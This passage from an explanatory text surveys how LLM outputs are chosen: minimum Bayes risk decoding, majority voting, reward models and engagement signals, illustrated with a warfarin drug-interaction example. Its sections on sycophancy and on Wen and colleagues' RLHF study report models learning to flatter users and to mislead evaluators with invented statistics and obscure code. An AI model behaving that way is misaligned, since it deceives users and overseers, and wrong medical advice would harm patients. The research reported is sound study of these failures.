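The sum runs over every answer y′ that the model might give. The utility u(y, y′) measures how good it would be to output y if y′ were the ideal answer. In practice, it is usually a similarity score.

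The rule comes from decision theory, which tells someone facing an uncertain situation to work out how well each action would turn out in each possible case, weight the results by the probability of the cases, and take the action with the best average. A walker may carry an umbrella on a day that will probably stay dry, because a soaking costs more than the extra weight. In MBR decoding the action is to output y, and the uncertain fact is what the ideal answer would be. (The "risk" in the name is expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility.)

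Suppose u is 1 for an answer compared with itself, 0.9 between B and its paraphrase C, 0.7 between D and either B or C, and 0 for every other pair. The expected utility of B is then 0.18 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.7 = 0.401.

| Answer | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| B ("No", with the reason) | 0.18 | 0.401 |
| C (paraphrase of B) | 0.16 | 0.399 |
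| D (longer B) | 0.11 | 0.348 |
| E (wrong "Yes") | 0.25 | 0.250 |

B wins, although A is the most probable single text, because C and D resemble B and nothing resembles A.

One weak point in the argument is the assumption that the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one. In the warfarin example, MBR decoding treats the 0.25 probability of "Yes" as a 25% chance that "Yes" is right. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that few earlier papers considered this weakness.

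### Estimating the average from samples

Because no program can sum over all possible texts, Eikema and Aziz draw a set of samples from the model and use them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the ideal answer. The program scores each candidate against every sample and returns the one with the highest average. With 30 samples this takes 900 comparisons, and doubling the samples quadruples that number.

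A rare bad output does little harm under this procedure. An empty translation, for example, resembles none of the others, so its average score is very low. Counting repetitions could not separate an empty translation from a good one if every sampled translation were different. This happened for between 41% and 87% of the sentences in Eikema and Aziz's test sets, depending on the language pair, when they drew 1,000 translations of each sentence.

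Small sets of samples give noisy averages. In the warfarin example, MBR decoding returns correct advice about 70% of the time with 30 samples and about 98% with 300, compared with 45% for a single sample.

### Majority voting as a special case

If u is 1 for two identical texts and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of y is p(y|x). Eikema and Aziz point out that MAP decoding is therefore MBR decoding with a very strict utility, and add that nobody judges translations so strictly.

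Exact match makes more sense when it applies only to the final answer. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer several times, and the program returns the most common answer, ignoring the reasoning. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) write this as MBR decoding with a u that puts both answers into a standard form and gives 1 if they are equal. The vote adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to an answer, which is useful in mathematics, where many lead to the same number. In the warfarin example, voting on the verdicts gives "No" 45%, the refusal 30% and "Yes" 25%.

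### Results in translation and open questions

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR decoding with 30 samples on the translation models described earlier. They used METEOR, which measures how closely two translations match word by word, both as the utility and to score the results against human translations. The last column shows the score when the human translation is used to pick the best of the 30 samples.

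| Languages paired with English | Beam search | One sample | MBR decoding | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, text like the training data | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, test set | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, text like the training data | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, test set | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR decoding is far better than a single sample in every case. On average, it beats beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce and the models less certain, but loses for German. The advantage in Nepali and Sinhala is less consistent than the paper claims. On the test sets, it came entirely from translating out of English, and beam search stayed slightly ahead when translating into English (17.2 against 16.6 for Nepali). The comparison also favours MBR decoding because it uses METEOR, the same metric that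 MBR decoding was maximising.

For open questions, word overlap is a crude test of whether two answers agree. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used Prometheus-2-7B as an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. It takes the user's request, a scoring guide, one candidate, and a second candidate presented as the reference answer, and grades the first candidate from 1 to 5. The same judge can grade without a reference, which allows a direct comparison with best-of-n.

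Five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each generated 30 candidates. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a grader prefers a model's response over GPT-4's on a set of 805 requests, with a correction for length. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points of win rate) | MT-Bench |
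|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Best-of-n, judge without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR, token similarity (BERTScore) | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR, similarity of whole-text embeddings | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| MBR, judge with a reference | +3.62 | +0.28 |

MBR decoding with the judge as its utility gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 a win rate of 23.4% on AlpacaEval, above the 22.8% that the 70-billion version reached with greedy decoding. It also beat best-of-n on MT-Bench with all six judges that Wu and colleagues tried. They suggest that judges grade better when they have something to compare with, and that averaging over many references reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The second explanation complicates the comparison, because MBR decoding made about 30 times as many judgements per request as best-of-n. Both benchmarks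 also use GPT-4o as the grader, so the results depend on the reliability of LLM judges both in choosing the outputs and in grading them.

The gain levelled off at around 20 candidates. It was larger for writing than for mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that fewer of the candidates are good in those two areas and that the judge is less reliable at identifying them. To avoid so many comparisons, they also trained each model on its own MBR winners and losers. After three rounds, greedy decoding with the trained models generally matched MBR decoding with the originals.

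### Building an answer that no sample contained

The methods described above can only choose among the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each sample into a structured object, such as a label, a set or a graph of facts, and calculates the best object directly. For a question with several correct answers, the object is a set, and the loss is the number of items wrongly included or left out. The best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If three samples are {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}, the result is all three oceans, which no sample listed.

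With 20 samples from each of four models, this method had the lowest loss on sets, summaries and translations. The gains were smaller on measures it was not minimising. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the loss on sets fell from 0.674 with beam search to 0.601, but the F1 score, which balances missing items against wrong ones, stayed at 0.684. The same model's summaries did improve on one such measure, AlignScore, which checks a summary's facts against its source and rose from 0.843 to 0.889.

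Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues add information from outside the model by using a reward model to weight the votes. Each sample y′ gets a score R(y′), and its vote counts in proportion to exp(R(y′)/β). These weights come from the distribution that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the model's own distribution. That distribution is p(y|x) exp(R(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one, and the method runs MBR decoding on it.

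Suppose three samples answer 12 with a reward of 0.3 each, and two answer 15 with a reward of 0.5 each. With β = 1 the weighted votes are 4.05 and 3.30, so 12 wins. With β = 0.1 they are about 60 and 297, so 15 wins. A very large β gives plain voting, and a β near zero gives best-of-n.

On MATH500, the method mostly equalled or beat the better of best-of-n and a simpler weighted vote. This is useful because which of the two was better depended on the models. On HumanEval, where exact match works very poorly because correct programs rarely look alike, the method stayed close to best-of-n, the strongest alternative. The method needs a suitable β. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues used 0.1 for most pairs of models, but 0.001 for a pair whose reward model was much stronger than the model writing the answers.

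### The choice of utility brings the goal back in

The choice of u affects which text is selected. Suppose u counts shared words in the warfarin example. B, C, D and E all mention the same drug and the headache, so u might give any two of them 0.5. E, the dangerous answer, then has an expected utility of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.475, ahead of B at 0.44, because u gives 0.5 even to a pair in which one answer says "Yes" and the other says "No".

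Reasonable objectives can select different answers from the same samples. If a model grades an essay five times and gives 4, 4, 7, 8 and 9, exact match selects the most frequent grade, 4. Minimising the average absolute error selects the median, 7, and minimising the average squared error selects the mean, 6.4. The best choice depends on whether a grade close to the correct one is nearly as good as the correct grade, which the samples can't determine.

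Sameness is often much easier to define than quality. A short program can check whether two answers to a mathematics problem are equal without being able to solve the problem. Choosing u is mostly a matter of deciding which differences between answers matter, such as the verdict on ibuprofen but not the greeting. For a poem or a business plan, though, deciding which differences matter is nearly as hard as defining quality.

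### Agreement is not correctness

The classical argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters decide independently between two options, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 94% of the time.

Majority voting would bring a model with 80% accuracy close to 100% if 80% of its samples were right on every question, but would change nothing if the model were always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Samples from one model are drawn independently but from the same distribution, so a larger vote only makes it clearer which answer the model is most likely to give. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) states that with enough voters, the error rate of a majority vote settles at the probability of meeting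 a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Correlation also reduces what extra votes are worth. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where p is each voter's accuracy and ρ the average correlation between two voters. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred votes vary as much as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of votes gets past five.

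Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of truth in reasoning models, which people now use for hard problems. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and in some cases higher confidence predicted a wrong answer.

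In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of a Gemini model took three times as many calls as a single run but scored slightly lower, at 77.38 against 78.54. Two or more of the runs often misread a scene in the same way.

An obvious remedy is to poll different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that such a panel can be more accurate than repeated samples from one equally good model, because its errors are less correlated. The panel still fails where its members share a blind spot. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between open-weight models from different families. With these correlations, voters who are each 80% accurate would still have an error rate of 4% to 18% after an unlimited number of votes, which is 21% to 90% of the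 original error. If voters are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be a warning sign.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a case where voting worked poorly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some coincidence is inevitable with multiple-choice questions. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4% of questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a developer may not know in advance which model is best.

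Daheim and colleagues propose abstaining when even the best candidate has a low expected utility. Tomov and colleagues prove a result that supports this for questions with one true answer. MBR decoding picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. The true answer is one of the options, so that lowest loss cannot exceed the true answer's expected loss, which is the model's average distance from the truth. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the model is often wrong. In the warfarin example, the most common verdict has 45% of the probability, so at least 55% of samples must be wrong whichever verdict is right. Close agreement, however, does not prove that the model is right. A model that wrongly answered "Yes" 95% of the time would show almost no disagreement, so abstention would not protect the user.

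### Requests with no majority answer

An open-ended request can have several good kinds of answer, and the text most similar to all of them may be a poor example of any. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR decoding picks a response that mixes the two, because it partly resembles every other response in the pool.

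To measure how often this happens, they generated 3,000 pools of responses, each with equal numbers of several kinds, such as sentences, paragraphs, lists and tables. The MBR winner was also the best representative of its own kind in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the utility and 48.3% with BLEURT, a learned similarity measure. The equal numbers make these pools harder than a typical request, where one kind may dominate.

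Their remedies all reduce the influence of dissimilar answers. One groups the samples and runs MBR decoding within the largest group. Another multiplies u by a score for how similar two answers are in kind. The simplest replaces any utility below a threshold with zero or a small constant. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, a gain of 11 questions out of 80, but it slightly lowered the results on longer conversations and on AlpacaEval. Grouping gave smaller gains but improved all three. Eikema and colleagues found no clear sign that the methods helped more where responses varied more, so there is some doubt about why they work.

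Setting the threshold also requires care. In the warfarin example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the similarity between B and C but drops D's similarities, and B beats the refusal by only 0.324 to 0.300. At 0.95, each answer's score comes only from itself, and the refusal wins again.

For questions with a set of answers, Tomov and colleagues' method can return an empty set. If three samples each name a different ocean, no ocean appears in half of them, so the best set is empty. That is a reasonable way to abstain on a factual question, but it doesn't help a novelist who asks for an opening line. Returning the line that most resembles the other samples probably wouldn't help much more.

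The same preference for typical answers affects the warfarin question. D, the fullest answer, is probably the best for the user, but it ranks below B at every threshold because few other samples include its extra advice. To rank D first, a program would need to score an answer's content regardless of how many other samples share it.

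## Predicted human preference

A reward model scores an answer on its content, even if few other samples share that content, so D, the fullest answer to the warfarin question, can rank first. Raters read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one, and developers train the model to predict their choices.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

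P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Suppose that a reward model scores the five warfarin answers as follows:

| Answer | Score | Predicted share of raters who prefer D to it |
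|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | 0 | 82% |
| B ("No", with the reason) | 1.0 | 62% |
| C (paraphrase of B) | 0.9 | 65% |
| D (longer B) | 1.5 | – |
| E (wrong "Yes") | 0.8 | 67% |

Best-of-n now returns D whenever D is in the pool.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to reduce a loss on each comparison:

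loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer that the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. If a rater chooses D over B, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If the rater chooses B, it is 0.97, and training pulls the two scores towards each other. Over many raters who choose D 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest when D leads by about half a point.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss, so developers set the zero by convention. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.5 on one question and 1.0 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first answer is better. The highest-scoring draft in a pool of sixteen isn't necessarily acceptable either. If all sixteen are wrong, best-of-n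 returns the one that raters are predicted to like most.

The size of a difference is also easy to misread. It measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, which is different from how much better the answer is. A clumsy sentence that every rater notices can cost more points than a wrong dose that one rater in ten notices. In the table, B leads E by only 0.2, so the model expects 55% of raters to prefer the correct "No" to the dangerous "Yes". Pharmacists might choose B almost every time, and a reward model trained on their choices would put E far below it. The score is a prediction of what certain people would choose under certain conditions, including how much they knew and how long they had. (It also merges raters who disagree into one number, a problem for a later section.)

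### The case for asking people

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. A reward model can learn from those choices without anyone writing down the reasons. Likelihood training has no comparable information about quality, because it does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave this argument its first strong support in language models. The OpenAI team collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train summarisers to score well under them, with a KL penalty that kept each summariser close to its starting point.

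Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of the first model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the human ones, but raters preferred them about 65% of the time even after a correction for length.

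The same work compared how well the reward models and likelihood predicted which summary raters would choose. When both summaries came from a model already trained on human feedback, log-probability under the imitation-trained models matched the raters' choices no more than half the time. The reward models matched them 62% of the time, which is modest but above chance.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used a reward model at generation time. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser, first by having it imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. For each new question, the best system made 64 attempts, each with its own browsing, and returned the answer that the reward model scored highest.

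Raters preferred the selected answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time, to answers written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model helped less, as raters preferred its answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found.

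The 68% also shows that selection could have worked much better. If a rater had a fixed ranking of answers and the reward model reproduced it perfectly, the best of 64 would beat a fresh attempt 64 times out of 65, or about 98% of the time. Real raters are too inconsistent for any reward model to reach that figure, but 68% is far below it.

### Approval and benefit

As with the pharmacist's predicted grade, an answer can get a high reward and still not help the user, for two reasons. The reward model may wrongly predict how raters would judge the answer, or raters may approve of an answer that does the user no good.

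In early studies, reward models agreed with human raters almost as often as the raters agreed with one another. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained three reward models on different datasets, and these predicted the preferred answer 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time. The model that reached 80% was trained on data in which a program, rather than people, had chosen the better answer.

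These accuracies are weak evidence of benefit to the user, because the raters' choice is defined as the right answer. Raters can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, and researchers have measured four such reasons.

**Length.** Longer answers tend to get higher rewards, sometimes deservedly. D is longer than B because it contains warning signs that the user needs. To find out how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into groups of similar length and measured the rise in reward within each group. This rise was only 2% of the total gain on the WebGPT comparisons, 27% on synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already near the maximum length.

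They then trained models with a reward that depended on length alone. On the WebGPT questions, these models' answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for models trained with the real reward model. The judges were language models standing in for human raters, and they may also be biased towards longer answers. Returning the longest of eight samples worked much less well, with win rates of 48%, 57% and 52% on the three datasets, so training had changed more than length.

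Much of this bias seems to arise in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether human evaluators and the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the improvement made a summary shorter, the evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6%. A model can easily learn a slight preference for longer summaries from the data and exaggerate it.

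In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to grade 900 outputs for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall grade most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer.

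Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear which influenced the other, since a good answer may also sound more assured. The errors that raters missed are better evidence of bias because the researchers had a separate estimate of the truth in those cases.

**Agreement with the user.** Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer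 more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

Later work narrows this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore encourage flattery only in some cases, depending on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters. Where they do, users may not notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

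**Familiar phrasing.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour typical text because it is easy to read and fits what they expect. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = g(x, y) + w log p(y|x)

where g is the answer's true usefulness, p(y|x) is its likelihood under a base model, and w is the strength of the bias. To estimate w, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and tested whether the more likely one got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with a w of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

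This brings likelihood back into an objective that was supposed to replace it. Maximising expected reward with a KL penalty of weight β gives a distribution proportional to

p(y|x)^(1 + w/β) × exp(g(x, y)/β)

For equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, which leaves the power distribution from the discussion of likelihood. If w equals β, the exponent is 2, so a wording that was twice as probable as an equally good one becomes four times as probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep this bias, because the bias is in the judgements themselves. The paper also finds that a loss of variety does not always occur, since some models are more varied than the text they should resemble.

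The measurement has two weaknesses. Pairs with equal correctness can still differ in clarity, and clear text may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate also uses the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the total for the whole answer, so the measured w can't be substituted directly into the exponent.

All four biases apply to the warfarin question. E sounds confident, gives the user the answer they probably wanted, and repeats what most people hear about ibuprofen. If these qualities added 0.8 to its score, E would reach 1.6 and overtake D. Best-of-n with sixteen draws would then almost always return the dangerous answer.

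### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimising predicted approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. They chose two tasks where they could check correctness separately from human approval. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

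For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained models with two different rewards. One reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models, and the other on the judgements of evaluators who had assessed answers and arguments as well as they could without a time limit. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Because evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, they instead rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as two humans' judgements correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

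People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten programming students had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Outputs that evaluators misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
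| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, untimed evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers better, using invented statistics and consistent arguments. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Evaluators spent about as much time as before on answers and slightly more on programs, so they had not become careless.

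To check whether badly done reinforcement learning explained their results, Wen and colleagues used the same method to train models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

The result is limited evidence about human approval in general. No human rated outputs during training, which used predicted or simulated approval instead. The people evaluating answers had three minutes, too little time for most people to read the passage in full. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Best-of-n also differs from reinforcement learning because it only selects from what the model already produces, so it can't develop a new style of argument. But if one of sixteen drafts contains an invented statistic that raters find convincing, selecting by predicted approval will favour that draft.

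### Which standards can anyone learn?

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask the more basic question of whether judgements of past answers contain enough information to choose well among new ones. In their model, every answer is either good or bad, the true standard belongs to a known class, and the language model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. A learner sees example prompts, each with k sampled answers and the good ones marked. Given a new prompt and k new samples, it has to choose a good answer with probability at least 1 − ε.

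Getting a good answer into the pool is easy, since (1/γ) log(1/ε) samples are enough. In the warfarin example γ is 0.45, so eleven samples suffice for 99% certainty. Choosing a good answer from the pool depends on a quantity that Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. Given d pairs of answers, there are 2ᵈ ways to label one answer in each pair good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d pairs can be labelled in all these ways by standards in the class. They prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

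Suppose an answer must be shorter than some unknown limit. No standard of this kind accepts the longer of two answers and rejects the shorter, so the dimension is zero, and a learner can always choose the shortest answer without any data. If the standard might instead require answers to be longer than some limit, the dimension is one, because a single informative pair shows whether the limit is a maximum or a minimum. Now suppose there are infinitely many prompts, and what counts as good on each is unrelated to what counts as good on the others. The dimension is then infinite, and no amount of data about old prompts helps with a new one.

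The proof is constructive. The learner trains a program to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates, which resembles what reward models do in practice. But the proof relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that raters mark individual answers, which gives more information than comparisons, because a rater who prefers one answer to another may think both are bad. The second is that the marks follow the true standard. If raters accept persuasive wrong answers, the theorem shows at best that a learner can discover what raters accept.

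### Repairs

The most direct remedies alter the scores. A developer can subtract points for length, but this also penalises useful detail. If D is six sentences longer than B, a penalty of 0.1 for each extra sentence lowers D's score to 0.9, below B's.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards length from the reward model by balancing the training data, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On the WebGPT comparisons, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Most of what the reward model had learned from those comparisons was apparently a preference for length. Augmenting the training data worked better, reducing the correlation to 0.35 while keeping accuracy at 62.5%. Changes to the reinforcement learning usually shortened the outputs, but none of them worked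 on all three datasets.

Sharma and colleagues found a way to reduce sycophancy without retraining. They added a request for truthful responses to the conversation before the reward model scored each answer. Best-of-n with these scores gave more truthful answers than best-of-n with the ordinary scores. The reward model evidently contained some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

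A different kind of correction adjusts for the probabilities the language model already assigns to answers. Some generation-time methods sample from the same reward-weighted distribution as the weighted vote described earlier, p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1 and the scores in the table, E remains the most probable warfarin answer at 25%, ahead of D at 22%, because the model gave it a higher initial probability. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best reward under a fixed upper limit gives the maximum to answers whose usefulness is above a threshold and zero to the rest. The threshold equals the average usefulness of the resulting answers.

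With a maximum of 3, only D is above the threshold in the example, and its probability rises to 71% while E's falls to 8%. Stretching the original scores to the same range would give D 37% and E 20%. In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied more than 66% of the time on average against the alternatives. It does not change the result of ordinary best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, and it assumes that the learned score measures usefulness. If raters' biases raised E's score to 1.6, the method would give E a probability of 64%.

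Better judgements would address the problem closer to its source. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, after an earlier project in which raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. The trained raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Hosking and colleagues likewise found errors that crowdworkers had missed. Neither project compared otherwise identical reward models trained on the judgements of experts and of ordinary raters, so the benefit of expertise remains uncertain. Giving raters more time does not seem to be enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on untimed evaluations misled people about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena, and it was hardly more correct than before training.

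Quoted evidence can also help raters. WebGPT had to support its answers with passages from web pages, so raters could check whether the sources backed up a claim without researching the subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes judgements more accurate and more consistent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than plain GPT-3, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the quotations on raters from the effect of web access. Nakano and colleagues also warn that the procedure rewards a model for picking quotations that raters find convincing, even when the evidence as a whole points the other way. They suggest having models search for evidence on both sides.

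The most fundamental fix is to judge an answer after its consequences are known. Programming comes close to this, because a full set of tests shows what a program does rather than how it looks. Wen and colleagues' models became more correct and less misleading under that standard. Advice seldom produces a result so quickly, and a single outcome can mislead. Most people on warfarin who took one ibuprofen tablet would probably not bleed and would lose their headache, so they would report that E had served them well. The harm would show up only in a comparison of many patients, long after the program had to choose an answer.

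## User ratings, engagement and return visits

Companies that run chatbots can get feedback more quickly from users' reactions than from patients' outcomes. Users rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for a different reply, continue the conversation or leave, and may come back the next day. A developer can train a model to predict any of these reactions and rank drafts by its predictions, as with a reward model trained on paid raters' choices.

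Developers have used three kinds of user reaction as objectives. Explicit ratings are marks users give to single replies, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a number of stars. Conversation length is the number of messages a user sends in one session. Return visits, which companies call retention, are measured per user rather than per reply. Day-30 retention, for example, is the share of new users who use the product on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

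A search over drafts has to score each one before the user has seen any of them. A rating applies to one reply, but a return visit may follow hundreds, so a developer has to guess which replies brought the user back.

In the warfarin example, suppose that users give a thumbs-up to the refusal (A) 10% of the time, to B and C 50%, to D 45%, and to the wrong "Yes" (E) 70%. They like E because it lets them take the tablet they already have, and they can't see the bleeding risk when they rate it. A single sample then gets a thumbs-up 42% of the time. Best-of-n with sixteen draws and a perfect prediction of these rates raises this to almost 70%, because it returns E in 99% of cases instead of 25%. Someone who looked only at the ratings would think the system had improved a lot.

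### Why developers use behaviour

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. The same inference is attractive for chatbots, partly because there is so much data. Stiennon and colleagues paid for about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, whereas ChatGPT collects users' preferences between two replies millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

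The data also come from the product's own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators follow written guidelines, which may not match what everyday users care about. A rater can tell whether a character in a role-playing game stays consistent, but the player knows best whether the game is fun.

People involved in training OpenAI's GPT-4o told the Journal that it did well with users largely because it had learned from their head-to-head choices. Early versions that relied heavily on those choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users evidently cared about something the tests did not measure, which could have been a real benefit or flattery.

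### Choosing replies that keep people talking

The most direct use of user behaviour at generation time comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to lengthen the app's conversations without paying people to rate replies. They took 50 million partial conversations and labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages, with K usually 1 or 2. They then trained a small model to estimate the probability that a new reply would be engaging, given the conversation so far.

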